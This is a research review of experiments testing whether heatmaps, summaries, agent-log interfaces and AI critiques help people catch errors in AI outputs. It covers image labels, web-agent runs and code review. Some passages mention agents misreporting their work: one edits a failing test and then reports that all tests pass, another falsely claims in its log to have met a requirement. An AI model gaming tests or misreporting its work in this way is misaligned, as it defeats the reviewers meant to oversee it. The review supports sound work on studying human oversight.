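Several research groups have measured how well people perform with explanations and compared the results with automatic scores. Participants see one prediction at a time, such as the label for a photograph. These experiments directly test whether automatic scores can stand in for human performance, but only on outputs that a person can check completely, so applying the results to segmentation maps, code changes or agent logs is an inference.

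### Accepting or rejecting an image label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 lay people decide whether an image classifier's labels were correct. Every participant saw a photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the other groups also got one of four aids:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- an Extremal Perturbation heatmap, which marks the pixels that together give the classifier the most confidence;
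- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph and never consults the classifier;
- the three training photographs with the same label that the classifier's inner layers treat as most similar.

The photographs came from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. A third had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third had wrong labels because the researchers had made tiny changes to the photographs to fool the classifier. In the table, "all" includes the altered photographs, but the rates for correct and wrong labels exclude them.

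| Aid | ImageNet: all | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Dogs: all | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 85.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 89.1% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 83.8% | 60.4% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
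| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 89.3% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

None of the heatmaps helped people catch more wrong labels on ImageNet. On the dog images, Extremal Perturbation and the similar photographs made people more willing to accept a label, whether it was right or wrong. Participants with Extremal Perturbation accepted 4 percentage points more of the correct labels than those who saw only the confidence, but rejected 9 points fewer of the wrong ones. Few lay people can tell similar breeds apart, and a heatmap over a dog's body doesn't show which feature of the breed to look for.

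The prominent-object heatmap is a useful control because it contains no information about the classifier. It would fail the randomization check described earlier, which Grad-CAM passes. Although this automatic test easily detects the difference in faithfulness, people's overall accuracy was about the same with both heatmaps, with no detectable difference.

On a realistic mix of dog photographs, accepting every label with a confidence of at least 50% gave the right decision 81.1% of the time. People who saw the confidence did worse than this simple rule, with or without a heatmap.

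Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people did better on images where the heatmap matched a human annotation. They measured the match with IoU, the pointing game and a pass-or-fail version of IoU. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with people's accuracy were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

These correlations cover only the 150 images per dataset that the classifier labeled correctly, because the annotation marks the true object and a wrong label has no matching region. They therefore show whether people accept correct labels more often when overlap is greater, but not whether greater overlap helps them reject wrong labels.

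The outcomes for single images are also noisy, since only about two people judged each image with each aid. Suppose the true acceptance rate averages 89% and varies between images with a standard deviation of 14 points. Even a score that predicted those rates perfectly would correlate at only about 0.58 with the average of two people's decisions. An observed correlation of 0.22 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.38, which is still too weak for choosing between explanations of individual images but is not negligible. The correlations near zero would stay near zero after this correction.

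Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision did the ImageNet task. The five who were shown Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who were shown similar photographs 76.7%. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that experts get more out of Grad-CAM than lay people do.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) used three heatmap methods to rank the pixels in photographs of faces. They hid all but the top-ranked 5% to 60% of the pixels and asked 62 people whether each face was happy or angry. As an automatic score, they measured how well the classifier being explained did on the same masked photographs. People did best with a method called Guided Backprop at most levels of masking and worst with the plain gradient.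 The classifier's results gave no clear ranking of the methods, and the plain gradient sometimes came first.

This shows that the two evaluations can disagree, but the automatic one isn't obviously wrong. People could recognize an emotion from pixels that preserve the outline of a mouth, even if the classifier relied on something else. The task also measured how well people read faces rather than whether they noticed the classifier's mistakes.

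### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested faithfulness scores instead of overlap scores. They collected data from 1,150 people and analyzed about 720 after removing those who failed attention checks. The experiment went as follows:

1. A participant studies five images with the classifier's prediction for each. Depending on the group, the images come with a heatmap from one of six methods, no heatmap, or an uninformative one.
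2. The participant predicts the classifier's output for seven new images, without any heatmaps.
3. The participant repeats both steps twice with new images.

Removing the heatmaps for the test matters, because a heatmap could give away the prediction without teaching anything about how the classifier works.

The measure of success is utility:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them.

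A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. On one of the tasks, people who trained with Grad-CAM predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of outputs correctly in the three rounds, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without heatmaps. The ratios of the first group's scores to the second's average 1.34.

That task used a classifier that tells huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow, and participants had to discover this bias. In the second task, the classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used an ImageNet classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. Half of its predictions in the experiment were wrong, so participants had to learn when it fails.

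| Training aid | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, and the values below 1 in that column are within chance variation. Among the real methods, Saliency tied for last on the huskies and wolves and for first on the leaves, so any score that gives each method one fixed rank will be wrong for at least one of these tasks.

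Colin and colleagues plotted utility against deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful on the two tasks where heatmaps helped. An insertion score and a third faithfulness metric predicted utility no better. Faithfulness was also no lower on the fox task, so low faithfulness could not explain why the heatmaps failed there.

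With only six methods per task, however, the data can't rule out a fairly strong relationship. If the observed correlation were zero, the true one could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. The experiment doesn't support using deletion scores to choose a heatmap for people, but it doesn't prove that the scores are useless for this.

A measure of visual similarity tracked utility better. For each method, the researchers cut out the regions it highlighted in images of the two classes and used a model of human vision to score how similar those regions appear. Across the 18 combinations of method and task, the published similarity scores have a correlation of about −0.75 with utility, so heatmaps tended to help less when the highlighted regions looked alike. The fox heatmaps, which helped nobody, have higher similarity scores than most of the others. A heatmap doesn't show what to look for in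 the regions it highlights, so if it marks the ears of both foxes, a participant still has to work out which difference matters.

Much of this correlation comes from differences between the tasks. The measure may therefore be more useful for identifying pairs of classes where heatmaps won't work than for choosing the best heatmap for a given pair. The visual complexity of the heatmaps, a simpler measure, was only weakly related to utility.

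The fox result also fits a criticism by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. They point out that researchers do not agree on what heatmaps are for, and that most faithfulness metrics test answers to "why this class?" but neglect "why this class and not that one?" A participant who must predict whether the classifier will answer kit fox or red fox needs an answer to the second question, and a standard deletion score does not test such answers.

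### An experiment in which correctness mattered

Comparing existing heatmap methods on photographs has two drawbacks. The methods differ in sharpness, complexity and appearance as well as in faithfulness, and people can often recognize the object in a photograph without help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to avoid both problems.

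Their 200 participants saw line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line moved up and down at random across 200 points, and the researchers added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to a stretch of 30 points. The random movement produced similar peaks and valleys, so the important stretch was hard to find without the heatmap. The researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, but didn't otherwise change how it looked. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

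| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness mattered here. Reducing the overlap from 100% to 70% removed about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. With overlaps of 70% and 55%, nobody predicted more than three quarters of the answers correctly. With perfect heatmaps, some participants did very well, while others stayed near chance.

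But the effect was uneven. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, since the true loss could be anywhere from nothing to 15 points. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. A metric that correctly ranked a heatmap with 70% overlap above one with 55% would therefore be measuring a real difference that had little effect on these participants' performance.

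Baer and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons may have missed an effect because the methods' scores were often close together. Their own result supports this, since only large differences in correctness had a clear effect. They also cite three experiments in which deliberately wrong explanations made people worse at tasks such as classifying birds, though this may only be because people trusted the AI too much or too little.

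The experiment shows that an explanation's correctness can affect people, but not that an existing faithfulness metric measures that correctness. The researchers built the answer into the data, so they knew the overlap exactly, whereas a deletion test on a trained model can only estimate which parts mattered. The simulated AI also made no mistakes, so participants had no wrong answers to reject.

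Much of the contrast with the photograph experiments may come from whether people depend on the heatmap. Someone who can see that a picture shows a teapot can ignore a bad heatmap, but someone looking at an unfamiliar line can't. Reviewers of a large output are somewhere in between, because they could check any one part without the explanation but rely on it to decide which parts to check. If this comparison holds, the correctness of an explanation will matter more for large outputs than the photograph experiments suggest.

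### Simplified tasks and real decisions

In the last two experiments, people predicted an AI's answer. Researchers often treat this task, the forward simulation described at the start, as a stand-in for real decisions. Language models increasingly replace the people because studies with people are hard to scale. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can predict answers without using the explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's results on the prediction task carry over to real decisions.

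In both versions of the experiment, the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in a photographed meal. A simulated AI was right on 18 of 24 meals. For half of the meals, it explained its answer by showing four similar meals, and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, other participants answered the question themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with explanations.

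| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: participants who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real task: participants who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

In the simplified task, people's performance did not differ between the explanations. In the real task, people overruled the AI's mistakes much more often when the explanation showed similar meals. Overall accuracy was almost the same, about 74% and 73%, because the AI was right on three quarters of the meals.

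Preferences were misleading too, since people doing the real task preferred and trusted the ingredient lists but missed more of the AI's errors when using them. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the results. The simplified task forces people to study the explanation, while people doing the real task can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation. Participants in the simplified task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people doing the real task may have stopped reading them and relied on the AI.

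Each person saw only three of the AI's errors with each kind of explanation, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They also watched 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people did in the simplified task. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more closely, so an evaluator who asks reviewers to think aloud could overestimate how carefully they usually work.

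### Ratings and performance

A rating measures how good an explanation seems to a person, which is closer to plausibility than to auditing success. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether ratings at least differ between useful and empty explanations. Their 189 participants learned to choose the age at which imaginary people should claim US Social Security benefits. Everyone practiced on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group got no explanations. A second got empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. A third was given the reason, for instance that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

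On a test without explanations, the group that had been given useful explanations was off by an average of 2.52 years per answer, compared with 3.05 years for the group given empty ones and 2.87 for the group given none. The difference between the useful and empty groups was statistically significant, but those two groups were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

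Some ratings were related to performance. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (correlation −0.39), as did people who felt that the explanations had helped them understand (−0.32). Satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). An evaluator who has to use a questionnaire should therefore ask what people learned rather than whether they liked the system. Even then, the ratings may reflect the person more than the explanation. Shymanski and colleagues compared the average ratings of how much useful and empty explanations helped, and the difference was inconclusive.

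Bad explanations may also make ratings less informative. In the line-graph experiment, participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so the ratings could not be used to detect poor performance when the heatmaps had errors, which is when detecting it matters most.

Automatic metrics do not predict ratings well either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics with people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations, such as that a model would have called a mushroom edible if it didn't smell of fish. A group of 167 people rated the explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. About 24 people rated each one, so the average ratings are much less noisy than the results of the photograph experiment, which had two decisions per image.

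Only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating across all 85 explanations (0.31). It measures how much closer the changed input is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. The direction of the significant correlation is uncertain because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no." Unless the researchers reversed the scores first, people tended to give worse ratings to explanations that did better on this metric.

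Some correlations within single topics were stronger than the overall ones, and they differed between topics. One metric measures how independent the changed features are of one another. It correlated negatively with ratings of explanations about mushrooms and positively with ratings of explanations about obesity. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with ratings. Each topic had only 25 to 30 explanations, enough to detect strong relationships but not moderate ones.

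Combining the metrics didn't solve the problem. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model. In the case they show in most detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination explained 33% of the variation in ratings not used to fit the model, and the average for that kind of model was 7%. The 33% is inflated because it is the best of 127 results. Nobody in the study had to make a decision with the explanations, so none of these results measures performance. A metric that predicted the ratings perfectly might still give high scores to explanations that hide errors.

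### Newer models and the purpose of faithfulness scores

The photograph experiments used classifiers and heatmap methods that are now old. Models now make fewer mistakes, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to see, so the accuracy figures and utilities probably don't apply to newer models. Other findings depend less on the technology. The line-graph experiment used no trained model, and accepting a recommendation without studying the explanation is a human tendency. But explanations have also changed, and fluent text from a language model may affect readers differently from a heatmap.

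The objection that the scores were close together is stronger against the comparisons of heatmap methods than against the image-by-image correlations. On many of the photographs, the heatmap barely overlapped with the object, and people often made the right decision anyway.

A more basic objection is that faithfulness scores were never meant to measure usefulness. Colin and colleagues give the example of a list of all the classifier's parameters, which is a perfectly faithful explanation but a useless one. Jacovi and Goldberg use a random heatmap to illustrate that people can also do well with an unfaithful explanation. On this view, a weak correlation with human performance is not evidence against a deletion test, which could still accurately measure what the model relied on.

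Mayne and colleagues separate the two less strictly, defining a faithful explanation as one that should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. By that definition, an explanation that never improves anyone's predictions is not faithful. But their observers were language models, and an explanation could contain the necessary information in a form that people can't use.

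The objection defends faithfulness scores as measures of faithfulness, but it doesn't justify the common practice of using them to choose explanations for people. The line-graph results suggest using the scores only to rule out explanations that are badly wrong. An evaluator could discard any heatmap that does no better than a random one on a deletion test, then have people use the remaining heatmaps to decide whether to accept or reject real outputs. The test would need to include enough wrong outputs to measure how many of them people catch.

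## Experiments in which people check long or dense outputs

Some researchers have given participants outputs that take longer to read than a single prediction, such as the log of an agent that visited a series of websites or a program of up to several hundred lines, and counted the errors participants found. Most of these studies are small, and few report both how often people caught errors and how often they accepted correct work.

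### Errors that people missed in a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its log contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

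In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it while it worked. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

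The agent's most common error in the aquarium task was estimating the youth price when it could not find it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

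In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The log includes the agent's own descriptions of its actions, so people can't rely on it as much as on a bare record of commands.

Some participants noticed a problem and let it pass, so these failure rates don't measure how often people missed errors. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and considered that good enough. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. The study also tested only one interface, so it can't show how much the log's design contributed to the failures.

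### Why a reasonable process misled people

In the second study, participants judged finished runs using three kinds of summary, which the researchers made by hand. The first was a flowchart that showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The second, a citation summary, was a short text whose claims linked to marked screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. The full log was always available.

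| Summary | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

(The counts follow from the published percentages. On some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a right verdict.)

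The comparison between the summaries is weak because each was tested on different tasks, and only two tasks per summary had wrong answers. If one of the two errors in the flowchart tasks was unusually hard to spot, that alone could explain the flowchart's low score. Even if the tasks had been equally hard, a gap of six in 23 could be due to chance.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." Others were reassured that the summary contained evidence for each point, but did not examine the evidence closely.

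A reasonable process is poor evidence of a correct answer because a summary describes the plan, and the errors were often in how the agent carried out a step. The correct steps in the aquarium task are to look up the prices, multiply the daily ones by four visits and subtract. A flowchart with a box for "find the youth price" would look almost the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. The developers in the interviews described earlier who treated an agent's plan as a guide to its work could miss the same kind of error.

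Checking the process is still useful for finding missing or unsuitable steps. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. Participants also found it hard to do without the process. They opened the full log eight times with the list of requirements and assumptions, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. This extra reading may be one reason the list took longest and had the best results.

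The list also included the agent's assumptions, which a record of actions leaves out. If an agent never looks for a resident discount, the log has no entry about one, but readers can see from a line such as "assumes the family lives outside Washington" that there was a choice. Several participants praised the assumptions, and one liked that the list showed what the agent had been unable to find.

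### A faster interface that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant passages and screenshots in the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard log. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

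The study reports effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, when participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 3.64 out of 7 with the standard log and 4.82 with the new interface. The difference of 1.18 is 0.88 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.85.

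| Measure | Standard log | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published figures imply that participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the standard log and none with the new interface, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The slight gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from accepting two more correct answers.

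The speed and confidence results are also uncertain. The interval for time includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. The confidence calculation treats the 22 missed errors as independent, although they came from only 12 people.

The check marks are one likely reason for misplaced confidence. The researchers filled in the list by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported in the log that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. An automated version that relied on the log would do the same. Readers may take the agent's claim and the check mark as two separate pieces of evidence, although the check mark is based only on the claim.

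Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. Many participants repeated the task themselves in the browser, which probably reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several doubted they would make that much effort in everyday use, so people outside the laboratory may catch fewer errors with either interface.

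### Showing the evidence behind an answer

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) present a system of the same name for checking web agents. It replaces most of the agent's log with the web pages that the answer relied on. The language model GPT-5.4 selects the pages. The system then reopens each one with the agent's search terms and filters in place and highlights the relevant passages. For example, if a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and the agent searched in Highland Park, the user can see the wrong location and change it on the page.

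To test HANSEL's selection, two people spent about 20 hours labeling 96 logs. Tracing or verifying the answers required only a quarter of the 1,177 steps and 211 of the 497 pages. HANSEL selected 227 pages, including about 182 of the 211 needed (80.2% precision, 86.3% recall). It also highlighted 532 passages, of which 446 were relevant and visible on the page. Some of the others came from the language model's reasoning and did not appear on the page.

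These scores measure how well HANSEL finds the evidence behind the agent's answer, not evidence that would prove the answer wrong. A page that the agent never opened cannot count as missed, and the language model has instructions to leave out plans that the agent abandoned. An extractor could therefore have perfect precision and recall even if the agent overlooked a cheaper apartment on another page. However, if the agent answers from memory without visiting a relevant page, HANSEL has no evidence to display, and the user can see that it is missing.

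In the user study, 14 people each checked eight answers, four of them wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and an ordinary interface that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces included the full log. Participants had five minutes to submit the right answer by accepting or correcting the agent's answer.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, tasks answered correctly | 168 s | 130 s |
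| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was correct | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |

The differences in time and confidence are statistically significant, but the overall difference in accuracy is not (p = 0.29). For wrong answers, the gap of seven percentage points is a difference of two trials. Even if all the trials were independent, the true effect could be anywhere from 18 points worse to 32 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, an experiment would need roughly 700 wrong answers per interface, or about 350 participants if each person saw two per interface, as in this study.

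The last row of the table also understates how often people noticed an error, because a participant who rejected a wrong answer but submitted a wrong correction counts as a failure. A study of auditing success would record rejections and corrections separately.

Session recordings help explain the gain in speed. With the ordinary interface, people often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, and they finished only two of the 42 correctly answered tasks without leaving the interface. With HANSEL, they finished 23 of 46 without leaving it. Staying in the interface saves time, but it removes a check that doesn't depend on the agent's choice of pages. Zhang and colleagues report that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted the answer, which is the same mistake the flowchart seemed to encourage. Overall accuracy did not fall,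 but the study is too small to rule out a fall in accuracy when the agent's answer was wrong.

### Looking up facts in a log

A better layout can help people find answers faster and more accurately when they know what they are looking for. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface of the same name that displays an agent's log as an activity feed, a timeline and a list of commands. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one log in AgentGUI and a similar number about a different log in a standard dashboard. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One person scored 50% with the dashboard, which accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

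The quiz questions covered such things as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, and the quiz included guidance on where to look. Auditors rarely get such guidance. In the earlier example of an agent that edited a failing test before reporting that all the tests passed, someone who was asked "Did the agent change any tests?" could quickly find the edit in a well-designed log, but an auditor would have to think of the question first. The experiment is good evidence that AgentGUI makes lookup faster, but it did not test whether people notice errors that nobody has told them to look for.

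### Code review with AI comments

In code review, AI often contributes a critique, a list of suspected faults in the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested critiques with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors. The developers carried out 72 reviews. They worked without help in a third of them, started from a review by GPT-4 in another third, and started from a review that covered every planted issue in the rest. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves but told the developers that an AI had.

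| Measure | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the developer's final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time, average | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence (1–5), average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the planted issues on average. The developers found hardly any of the rest, and they concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. If they had found half of the remaining issues, their final reviews would have covered about 71%, though that figure is probably optimistic because the issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder than average. The missed issues included serious ones, such as a function that used base 8 instead of 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

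Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing the AI's comments only after the developer has reviewed the code. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably find more of the issues, but that could also make reviewers less inclined to look for the ones it misses.

The study doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, but their agreement doesn't prove that the issues were real. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two other developers gave the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional issues 1.6, so many of its comments were minor. The complete reviews contained no false comments, so they can't show whether developers would have rejected one.

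For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Experienced contractors reviewed short programs, either alone or starting from the model's critique, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each. On programs with known bugs, their reviews were more comprehensive with the critic than without it. Reviews written with the critic also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than those written alone, but fewer than the critic's own, so the contractors filtered out some of the model's false alarms and passed on others.

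A person had already caught the bugs in that comparison during ordinary work, so the result may not apply to bugs that people usually overlook. In a more direct test of overlooked problems, CriticGPT examined answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, and other reviewers then looked at the ones where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. For every flag that led reviewers to lower the rating substantially, they had to read about three that did not.

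A larger trial found a drawback to AI assistance. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had up to seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead.

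Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time and teams with an AI assistant 91%, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. Reproduction rates alone would not have shown this difference. The AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of the results, found fewer errors of every kind and took longer. The trial took place in 2024, so the 37% is weak evidence about current models. The teams were also checking code written by human researchers, whose mistakes may differ from an AI's.

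The complexity of code may affect reviewers' decisions more than whether an AI wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but labeling a revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the survey covered whole pull requests and the experiment covered single revisions. But people who report being more careful with AI code may not catch more of its errors.

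False alarms also take up time in everyday work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and the pull requests took longer to close on average.

### The missing experiment on segmentation

A limited search found no experiment that tests whether a proxy metric for segmentation explanations predicts how well people find errors in the maps. The search did not cover medical databases or research on object detection, so such a study may exist.

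The closest work found concerns models that answer questions about images. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) introduces heatmaps of the image regions that may lead a model into error, and reports that they helped users more than heatmaps of the model's attention alone. It also uses user studies to design an automatic score for how helpful a heatmap is, so that developers don't have to repeat the studies for every new method. This is a sensible way to build a proxy metric, but a score based on questions about photographs would need new tests with people before anyone used it for tumor boundaries.

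An experiment on segmentation could give doctors scans with segmentation maps, some correct and some with a boundary in the wrong place. Each doctor would see some maps alone and others with heatmaps that had high or low deletion scores. The doctors would accept or reject each map and mark any error they found. The marks are important because a map has thousands of parts, and a doctor could reject a faulty map because of a boundary that is actually correct. Some maps need to be shown without heatmaps because doctors can often see a misplaced boundary without help, just as people could recognize the objects in the photograph experiments.

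### Whether speed, confidence, preference and extraction accuracy predict error finding

The table compares changes in error finding with changes in measures that are easier to collect. AgentGUI is not included because its participants did not look for errors.

| Change in what people saw | Errors found | Time | Confidence | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements list instead of flowchart | 15 of 23, up from 9 | Longer | – | Higher |
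| Linked interface instead of standard log | 13 of 24 with both | Slightly shorter | Higher | – |
| HANSEL instead of ordinary interface | 19 of 28, up from 17 | Shorter | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-4 code review instead of none | Half with both | Longer, not significant | About the same | – |
| Complete code review instead of none | Nearly all, up from half | Longer, not significant | About the same | – |

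Checking did not get faster as people found more errors, and it took longer in the two comparisons with the largest gains in errors found. Checking time can fall because people find the relevant entry sooner or because they check less, and the time alone doesn't show which. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which reviewers also saw AI-generated fixes for the problems they had pointed out. Reviews took 5.5% longer because the reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes. The delay disappeared when the tool's developers collapsed the fixes by default. They considered this version safe because it did not slow down reviews, but some of the extra time had gone into checking AI-written code. Speed is a good reason to choose one interface over another only when people catch about as many errors with each.

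Changes in participants' confidence understated some improvements in performance and overstated others. With the complete code review, developers reported almost twice as many of the planted issues but were barely more confident. With HANSEL, confidence rose by 1.2 points out of 7, but the number of right answers rose only from 42 to 46 of 56.

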